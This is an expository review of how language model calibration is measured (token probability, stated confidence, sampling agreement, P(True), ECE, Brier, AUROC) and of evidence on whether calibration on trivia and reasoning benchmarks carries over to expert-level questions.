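# Calibration of language models on expert-knowledge questions, compared with general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks

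## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

A language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. Researchers therefore try to attach a *confidence* to each answer, which is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. A model is *calibrated* if these numbers match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

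Most early evidence that language models can be calibrated came from trivia, school-level science and general reasoning tests. But the people who most need trustworthy confidence ask specialist questions, such as whether two drugs interact or whether a weld will fail from fatigue. Researchers have now run a fair number of studies on whether good results on trivia hold for these questions, and the findings do not all agree. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because researchers measure confidence in several ways, and the same answers can look well calibrated on one measure and poorly calibrated on another.

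A language model's calibration depends on the set of questions used to measure it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives an extreme example. A confidence score that is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) is overconfident at every confidence level on the subset of questions the model got wrong. Nobody selects questions that way in practice, but selecting them by topic or difficulty can have a milder form of the same effect.

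*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to report confidence, calls this "failure prediction" and distinguishes it from calibration, because a score can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures.

### Where the number comes from

A model's answer does not arrive with a confidence attached. Researchers have to extract one, and they mostly use one of four methods.

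**Token probability.** A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve directly as the confidence. For a longer answer $y$ made of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_T$, in reply to a question $x$, the probabilities multiply:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, x)$$

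Each extra token shrinks this product, so a long answer looks doubtful merely for being long. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$. (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, write both versions as sums of logarithms, which comes to the same thing.)

Token probability measures how likely a particular piece of text is, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. A model splits its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", even though they are the same answer. Token probability also depends on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held fixed the answers of five open models on four question sets and changed only the prompt used to measure the probabilities. The average token probability was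 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

**Stated confidence.** Here the researcher simply asks, and the model writes a number. Kim and Kang's models received a request for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". For multiple-choice questions, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had models assign a probability to every option, and rescaled the numbers where they did not add up to one. Stated confidence needs no access to the inside of the model, so it works on commercial systems that hide their token probabilities. But the number is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that it tracks anything. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for their models to rate, the reference answer drew on average only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same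 question. (These were small models, most of them with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.)

**Sampling agreement.** The researcher puts the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the output, and counts. If 12 of 16 answers agree, those 12 get a confidence of 12/16, or 0.75. Somebody has to decide which answers agree, since wording varies; in their main experiments Matta and colleagues gave that job to the same language model that had written the answers. Semantic entropy is a well-known version of the idea. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, the method groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers together when each implies the other, and adds up the probability $p(c)$ in each group $c$. It then computes the entropy of the groups:

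$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log p(c)$$

The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as their meanings vary more. High entropy therefore means low confidence. Entropy can rank answers directly, but checking its calibration requires first converting it into a probability of being correct.

Sampling agreement requires many runs per question, and it assumes that a model's answers vary because it doesn't know the right one. But a model may repeat the same mistake in every run. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) mentions a proposed remedy, comparing the answers of different models, since they often make different mistakes. Answers can also vary when a model is competent. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that their larger models solved harder programming problems but often wrote different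 correct programs for the same problem.

**P(True).** The same paper, from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a method that asks the model about its own answer. The model first answers the question. A new prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence comes from the probabilities of the two letters:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

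P(True) is also a token probability, but of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer's wording, which largely avoids the problem with paraphrases. Its own weakness is that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated, with values typically close to 0.5, when the prompt contained no worked examples, but reasonably calibrated with twenty. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, at least on questions with short answers.

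### The formulas

For $N$ answers, let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in answer $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

The *overconfidence gap* is average confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

A positive gap means the model is overconfident on average, and a negative gap means it is underconfident. The gap is easy to interpret, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model that is very overconfident on half the questions and very underconfident on the other half can have a gap of zero.

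*Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example all those between 0.7 and 0.8, and compares average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. ECE is the average of these distances, weighted by how many answers each bin $B_m$ holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

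ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore report the gap alongside it.

*RMS calibration error* squares the distances before averaging and then takes the root:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) points out that the RMS version is never smaller than the version with absolute differences on the same bins. This matters when comparing an RMS figure from one study with an ECE from another. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) chose the RMS version for *Humanity's Last Exam*, their benchmark of very hard academic questions. Others have copied that choice, including *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which applies it to 398 research-level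 proof challenges in theoretical computer science.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each confidence and what actually happened, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - c_i)^2$$

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, expresses it as the square of the RMS calibration error plus refinement, the average of $\text{acc} \times (1 - \text{acc})$ over the confidence levels. Refinement is zero when the answers at each confidence level are all right or all wrong, and largest when half the answers at each level are right.

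*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, and 1 means a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, halving every confidence would not change it.

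### Ten answers, two models

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Model B gives its six right answers 0.95 and its four wrong ones 0.75.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average confidence | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | 0.27 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.33 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0.48 |
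| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

All ten of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so its calibration error is zero. Model B's answers fall into two bins. The upper bin holds six answers at 0.95 confidence, all correct, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.05. The lower bin holds four answers at 0.75 confidence, all wrong, so the difference is 0.75. Weighting these differences by each bin's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33. The gap between average confidence and overall accuracy is a little smaller, 0.27, because the slight underconfidence in the upper bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the lower one.

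Model A is perfect by ECE but useless by AUROC, while Model B is perfect by AUROC but bad by ECE. Both assessments are correct, and which one matters depends on what the user wants to do. A user who has time to check only four of the ten answers can catch all of Model B's errors by checking every answer with confidence below 0.9, but Model A's confidence scores don't help them choose which answers to check. However, a user who trusts Model B's confidence scores without checking will expect about three of those four answers to be right, when all four are wrong.

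The two models have nearly equal Brier scores, but Model A's 0.24 is all refinement and Model B's 0.23 is all miscalibration. You can't tell from a Brier score alone which problem a model has. The difference matters because miscalibration is easier to fix. If the pattern in Model B's answers holds on new questions, an engineer can fix it by relabelling 0.95 as 1 and 0.75 as 0. Relabelling can't help Model A, because it gives the same number for every question.

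ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. With all ten of Model B's answers in a single bin, its ECE falls to 0.27, the same as the gap. With a separate bin for each answer, Model A, which is perfectly calibrated, gets an ECE of 0.48. Having only ten answers exaggerates the problem. On tests of 734 to 1,155 questions, Kim and Kang found that switching between ways of estimating ECE changed their comparison of stated confidence and token probability by at most 0.027. Still, binning conventions differ even among studies that report "RMS calibration error". Matta and colleagues used 20 bins of equal width, and *AugMix* used bins of 100 answers each.

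Two studies can look at the same model and reach opposite conclusions, without either making a mistake, if they measure calibration differently. Kapikiran and colleagues report that calibration holds steady as questions get more specialised. Their measure, Calibration-AUC, is an AUROC, so their finding is about ranking, and ECE could have risen steeply on the same answers. Phan and colleagues report RMS calibration error, which doesn't show whether wrong answers received lower confidence than right ones.

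Calibration results also depend on how a model's confidence is extracted, so a claim that a model is badly calibrated is always about both the model and the method. In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability did clearly worse after a bare question, at 0.568, but better after the prompt that had produced the answers, at 0.757. Across their 20 combinations of model and question set, the change of prompt changed which method scored better in 8 under ECE and in 8 under AUROC, counting only reversals too large to be noise. Matta and colleagues compared three methods on one 30-billion-parameter model and 1,500 short factual questions. Sampling agreement had an RMS calibration error of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.825. Stated confidence and P(True) did worse because both were almost always near the extremes of the scale. Their calibration errors were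 0.778 and 0.700, and their AUROCs were 0.559 and 0.596. The order of the methods may well differ for other models and questions.

### Scoring "I don't know"

Some tests never collect a confidence number. They let the model decline to answer, which researchers call *abstention*, and they subtract points for mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, work out how large the penalty should be. Choose a threshold $t$ and tell the model about it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose chance of being right is $p$ can then expect, if it answers,

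$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. Answering pays only for a model that is more than $t$ confident, provided the confidence is accurate. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3) and 9 points at 0.9. Ordinary grading corresponds to $t = 0$, where mistakes cost nothing and a guess always beats a blank. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know".

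Abstention scoring tests the same ability as a calibration measure, only more coarsely. It registers which side of the threshold a confidence falls on and nothing else. Suppose Models A and B answer whenever their confidence exceeds $t$:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty per wrong answer | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0 | −3.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 6 |

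At a threshold of 0.5, both models answer every question and tie. At 0.7, Model A declines every question, while Model B answers all ten and is penalized for its overconfidence on the four it gets wrong. At 0.9, Model B answers only the six questions it gets right, which is the best any model could do without knowing more. A single abstention score, such as the Omniscience index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, therefore depends on the threshold its designers picked. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, which recovers much of the detail that a single score loses.

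### From trivia to expert exams

A handful of question sets turn up again and again in calibration research. Roughly in order from general to expert, they are:

| Question set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions with short free-text answers |
| SciQ | School-level science questions, multiple choice |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level |
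| MedQA | Multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, multiple choice, hard to answer by web search |
| MedXpertQA | Medical questions at the level of specialist board exams |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, from nearly 1,000 specialist contributors |

The order is only rough. GSM8K requires a chain of correct steps but almost no subject knowledge, so it is "general" in a different way from TriviaQA. MMLU covers such a wide range that some studies place it at the general end and others in the middle. Kapikiran and colleagues place it between TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams.

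Questions on the same subject can also differ in difficulty. TriviaQA has an anatomy question about where the intercostal muscles are (between the ribs), which many people without medical training could answer. Humanity's Last Exam has one about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

The hummingbird question is expert-level because the fact is rare, and someone who has never come across the number of tendons can't work it out by reasoning. Another question in the same exam defines a random process on the edges of a graph, and the solver must say for which classes of graph the process settles into a uniform distribution. Its difficulty lies almost entirely in the reasoning, since the question explains how the process works. A third gives a verse of a Hebrew psalm and requires the solver to list its closed syllables according to recent research on a medieval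 tradition of pronunciation, which takes both rare knowledge and care in applying it. This mixture is deliberate. Scale Labs built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, and its *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge as separate aims. An average over such an exam combines questions where the model lacks a fact with questions where it makes a reasoning error, and there is no particular reason to expect its confidence to behave the same way on both.

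"Expert-level" describes which people can answer a question, which is an imperfect guide to how often a model will answer it correctly. According to Scale Labs, the strongest models now match or exceed human performance on MMLU and GPQA. When a model correctly answers nearly all of a set of specialist questions, its confidence can't exceed its accuracy by much, even if few people could answer them.

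## How well calibrated are models on general knowledge and reasoning tests?

Much of the optimism about calibration goes back to Kadavath and colleagues, who tested models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text (*base models*). The larger models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. This held on the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench, a large and mixed collection of tests, on MMLU, and even on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for the models. Calibration usually improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. Across the BIG-Bench tasks, there was no noticeable relation between accuracy and calibration error.

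These results depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration on MMLU both got much worse, and the models chose the new option too rarely. Giving the models twenty worked examples did not help. With "none of the above" as an option, a model has to judge whether any of the other answers is right, not just which is best.

The same paper contains an early test of domain shift, which is a difference between the questions on which researchers check a model's confidence and those on which people use it. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each TriviaQA question they sampled 30 answers and used the share of correct ones as the training target. The predictor was very well calibrated on new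 trivia questions. They then tried it on arithmetic, Python programming, GSM8K and LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), and compared it with a second predictor trained on trivia and three of these other tasks, but not on GSM8K. The figures are for the 52-billion-parameter model:

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
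|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained predictor still ranked arithmetic questions well, with a higher AUROC than on trivia itself, but its confidence levels were inaccurate. Its Brier score was more than four times that of the predictor that had also trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA even its ranking was weak, because it gave nearly every question a low score. Most errors on unfamiliar tasks were due to underconfidence. But on GSM8K, which neither predictor had trained on, the trivia-trained predictor was underconfident and the more broadly trained one was overconfident. The direction of the error therefore can't be predicted just from knowing that the questions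 are unfamiliar.

### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also found that the base GPT-4's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on part of MMLU, but the released version's matched clearly less well. The released version had gone through *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so post-training had made the model's confidence less reliable without much effect on how often it was right.

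Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same loss of calibration in their own RLHF models. Raising the *temperature* to 2.5 largely corrected it on three different tests. This means raising each option's probability to the power 1/2.5, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. With two options, it changes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.86 and 0.14. The most probable option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. They warned, however, that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that no temperature can correct.

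Later work has mostly found the same contrast. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and chat versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On MMLU, the base versions had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, and the chat versions, in their normal chat format, between 0.11 and 0.42. (These figures count the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so they aren't directly comparable with most others.) On average, post-training itself raised ECE by about 0.13, and the chat format added another 0.03.

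They also found that a chat model is more confident in an answer when it appears as the model's own earlier reply than when the same answer appears in a user's message. The difference averaged 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.27 for confidence expressed in words such as "high". Presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining.

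*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models are calibrated. Training penalizes a base model for giving low probability to the text that actually came next. If, on some group of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer but is right only 60% of the time, moving some probability to other answers would lower the penalty, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument requires that the model can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up at each answer, and that the questions resemble a reasonable share of the training text.

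They then ran more than 650 experiments using sampling agreement on trivia, two sets of mathematics problems and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because earlier GPT models found them hard. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size, but many chat versions were overconfident. In one family, a version trained to imitate example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version trained further on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO) did not. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes the same distinction between imitation and training with DPO or reinforcement learning.

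Reasoning step by step also made models poorly calibrated on mathematics, as the theory predicts, because a model can't determine its final answer before working through the problem. The base models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave that answer.

### Eleven models on six question sets

Most people use post-trained models, and often the only measure of confidence they can get is the confidence the model states in its answer. Michael and colleagues tested stated confidence in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, in a preregistered study (one whose analysis plan is set in advance). Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku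 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

Overall, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. The direction of the error varied between question sets. Averaging the published results for the 11 models gives:

| Question set | Task | Confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN | Questions on a reading passage | 82.0 | 94.4 | −12 |
| SciQ | School-level science | 91.0 | 96.2 | −5 |
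| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 60.6 | 53.4 | +7 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92.4 | 82.0 | +10 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 68.9 | 52.1 | +17 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from the law school test | 84.0 | 58.6 | +25 |

The headline figures depend on the mix of questions. If each set counts equally, the averages are about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy.

For the LSAT row, Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of 230. No model scored close to the average accuracy of 58.6%. Four of them (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and both Geminis) got 95% to 97% right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven got 29% to 45% right, with an average confidence of 78%. GPT-4o, for example, got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%. The large gap between confidence and accuracy on logic puzzles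 comes entirely from these seven models, since the other four were slightly underconfident as a group.

HaluEval is also unusual because the models did not answer the questions themselves. Each prompt presented an answer as the model's own and asked for a confidence. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found inflated confidence in this situation. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 96%, although only 52% were correct. GPT-o3's average confidence was 54%.

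### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

Logic puzzles and science questions differ in much besides difficulty. To isolate difficulty, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, in which every question has the same form. The model is given a person's sex and the age they have already reached, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The task ranges from easy, such as a 20-year margin for a man who has already reached 80, to nearly hopeless, such as a 1-year margin when the model is told only the person's sex.

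No actual person's death is needed to score the answer, because US government life tables give the true probability. Let $q_i(s)$ be the chance that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ dies at that age. For someone who has reached age $a$, a guess of $k$ with a margin of $r$ years is right with probability

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - q_j(s)\bigr)$$

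where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving to age $i$. The researchers could therefore compare stated confidence with an exact probability on each question. They could also work out the best possible guess, and they defined a question's difficulty as 1 minus that guess's chance of success.

With the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With the 20-year margin, their confidence was 80.5%, and their guesses had a 92.0% chance of being right. The models were overconfident when the question was hard and underconfident when it was easy. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

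The explanation that Michael and colleagues favour is *regression to the mean*. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds to difficulty, but by less than accuracy does. A simple way to write this is to let $a$ be the true chance of being right and $c$ the average confidence at that level of difficulty:

$$c = m + b\,(a - m), \quad 0 < b < 1 \qquad \text{so that} \qquad c - a = (1-b)(m - a)$$

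The gap is positive when $a$ is below the crossing point $m$ and negative when it is above. In LifeEval, confidence rose by 46 points between the hardest and easiest margins while the true chance rose by 82, which makes $b$ about 0.56 and $m$ about 66%. Even with no special tendency toward overconfidence, a model with these values would look overconfident on any test where it gets less than two-thirds of the answers right and underconfident on any easier test.

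If expert exams are harder for the model, the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence on them, whatever their subject. The effect is still a failure of calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model would not show it. Every LifeEval question states the margin, so a model could lower its confidence accordingly. Michael and colleagues also doubt that noise fully explains the effect, because a model may lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

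The effect does not always appear. Kadavath and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and calibration on BIG-Bench, and Nakkiran and colleagues found none among base models that answered directly. Those studies used token probability and sampling agreement, so either post-training or the use of stated confidence could explain why other studies found the effect.

### Reasoning models and chat models

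On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. The reasoning models' predictions were only slightly better, with an average 54.2% chance of being right, against 52.8% for the chat models and a maximum of 56.8%. But their confidence was much closer to their accuracy, averaging 53.5%, while the chat models' confidence averaged 66.5%.

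Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does when questions get harder, and a slope of about 1 means that confidence stays the same. The slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, and its confidence averaged about 80%. Multiples of 5% made up 91% of the chat models' confidence ratings and 61% of the reasoning models'.

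Some models may have done well because they had memorized the life tables, which are public. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3, but in almost none from the two Claude Sonnet models. On answers without such evidence, the two Sonnet models' slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.26, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.99 for Claude Haiku 3, so memorization can't explain the whole advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash was classed as a chat model but had a slope of 0.24, which suggests that the reasoning models' advantage may partly reflect their being newer and stronger.

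Models were still overconfident on some tasks. The two Sonnet models were 81% and 71% confident on the LSAT puzzles, but each got fewer than half right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 99% confident on BoolQ and 85% accurate.

### With and without answer options

Four of the six sets in that study give the model a fixed choice of answers. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, measured how much this matters by asking six models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice. The models first answered freely, then chose among the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o-mini.

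| Model | Accuracy without options (%) | Accuracy with options (%) | ECE without options | ECE with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 73.4 | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20.4 | 65.4 | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5 | 47.4 | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 | 44.6 | 0.799 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8 | 44.0 | 0.810 | 0.361 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5 | 45.6 | 0.799 | 0.367 |

On the same facts, GPT-4o is badly calibrated without answer options and very well calibrated with them. Chhikara suggests that options improve the match between confidence and accuracy by constraining the model. However, the improvement seems to come mostly from accuracy rising towards a level of confidence that barely changed. Most of the error was overconfidence, so adding a model's accuracy to its ECE gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. For GPT-4o this is about 80% without options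 and 77% with them. For the three smallest models it is about 86% and 81%. Options make a question much easier (a blind guess is right a quarter of the time), so this looks like the hard-easy effect again.

Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast in somewhat newer models. On ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 94% confident and 93% accurate. On TriviaQA, where it had to write the answer itself, it was 88% confident and 46% accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 99.9% confident on both tests, but was 92% accurate on ARC and 60% accurate on TriviaQA. These TriviaQA scores are low for models of this generation, so overly strict marking of free-text answers may explain part of the gap.

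### Newer models

Developers publish little about the calibration of their recent models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found no calibration results in any of the reports, though each included results on dozens of tests. The evidence on newer models comes from outside evaluations that use fairly small tests.

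ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. They cover physical puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, and a model with that accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 0.827 would score 0.143. Its confidence must therefore have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

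Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst by far, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one, but was slightly worse at the high one, at 0.121.

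*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 on a test of mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.13, although it got only 41% right. Gemini 3 had the second-best accuracy but an ECE of 0.27. For almost all the models, the largest calibration errors were at high stated confidence.

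Some newer models are also still underconfident on easy questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models a quiz on reading values from pictures of charts and tables. Four of them were less confident than they were accurate, including Claude Fable 5, with 89% confidence and 97% accuracy. GPT-5.6 was almost exactly calibrated on average, with 98% confidence and 97% accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was as confident as GPT-5.6 but got only 84% right.

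## Why might calibration on general questions fail to carry over to specialist ones?

Calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of questions. For a set of questions $D$, let $g_D(c)$ be the share of correct answers among those the model gives with confidence $c$. The model is calibrated on $D$ if $g_D(c) = c$ at every confidence level it uses. A good result on $D$ carries over to another set $D'$ only if $g_D$ and $g_{D'}$ agree, which the definition of calibration does not guarantee.

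Suppose that when a model gives an answer with confidence 0.9, it is right 95% of the time on familiar material and 45% of the time on rare material. If $\pi$ is the share of these answers that concern familiar material, then

$$g_D(0.9) = 0.95\,\pi + 0.45\,(1-\pi) = 0.45 + 0.5\,\pi$$

| Test | Share familiar | Accuracy at confidence 0.9 | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 0.90 | 0 |
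| Mixed | 50% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Specialist | 20% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The model is the same in every row. It looks perfectly calibrated on the general test because slight underconfidence on many familiar questions cancels severe overconfidence on a few rare ones. A larger general test would not reveal the problem, because the same errors would cancel there too.

With any number of groups $k$, the formula becomes

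$$g_D(c) = \sum_k P_D(k \mid c)\; g_{D,k}(c)$$

where $P_D(k \mid c)$ is the share of answers at confidence $c$ that belong to group $k$, and $g_{D,k}(c)$ is the accuracy of those answers. A new test can change the mix of groups, as in the example, or the accuracy within a group, for example if the rare questions on a specialist exam are harder than the rare questions on a general one.

The mix of rare and familiar questions matters only among answers given with the same confidence. If the model had given the rare questions a confidence of 0.45, they would not have been in the 0.9 group, and both tests would have shown good calibration. The argument therefore depends on the empirical claim that models give rare and familiar questions similar confidence even when their accuracy differs.

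### Calibration within groups

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem as a matter of fairness. A bank could assign every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying a loan. These predictions would be calibrated for the group, but members who were likely to repay would lose out. They proposed a stronger requirement, *multicalibration*, under which predictions must be approximately calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, including groups that overlap. The collection can't include every possible group, because that would require perfect predictions, so they limited it to fairly large groups that a simple computation can pick out from the data. They proved that an algorithm can adjust any predictor to meet this requirement without making it less accurate overall.

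If a model is calibrated within each group, every $g_{D,k}(c)$ in the formula equals $c$, so their average also equals $c$ for any mix of groups. Calibration within groups therefore ensures overall calibration when the mix changes, but not when a new group is added or the questions within an existing group get harder.

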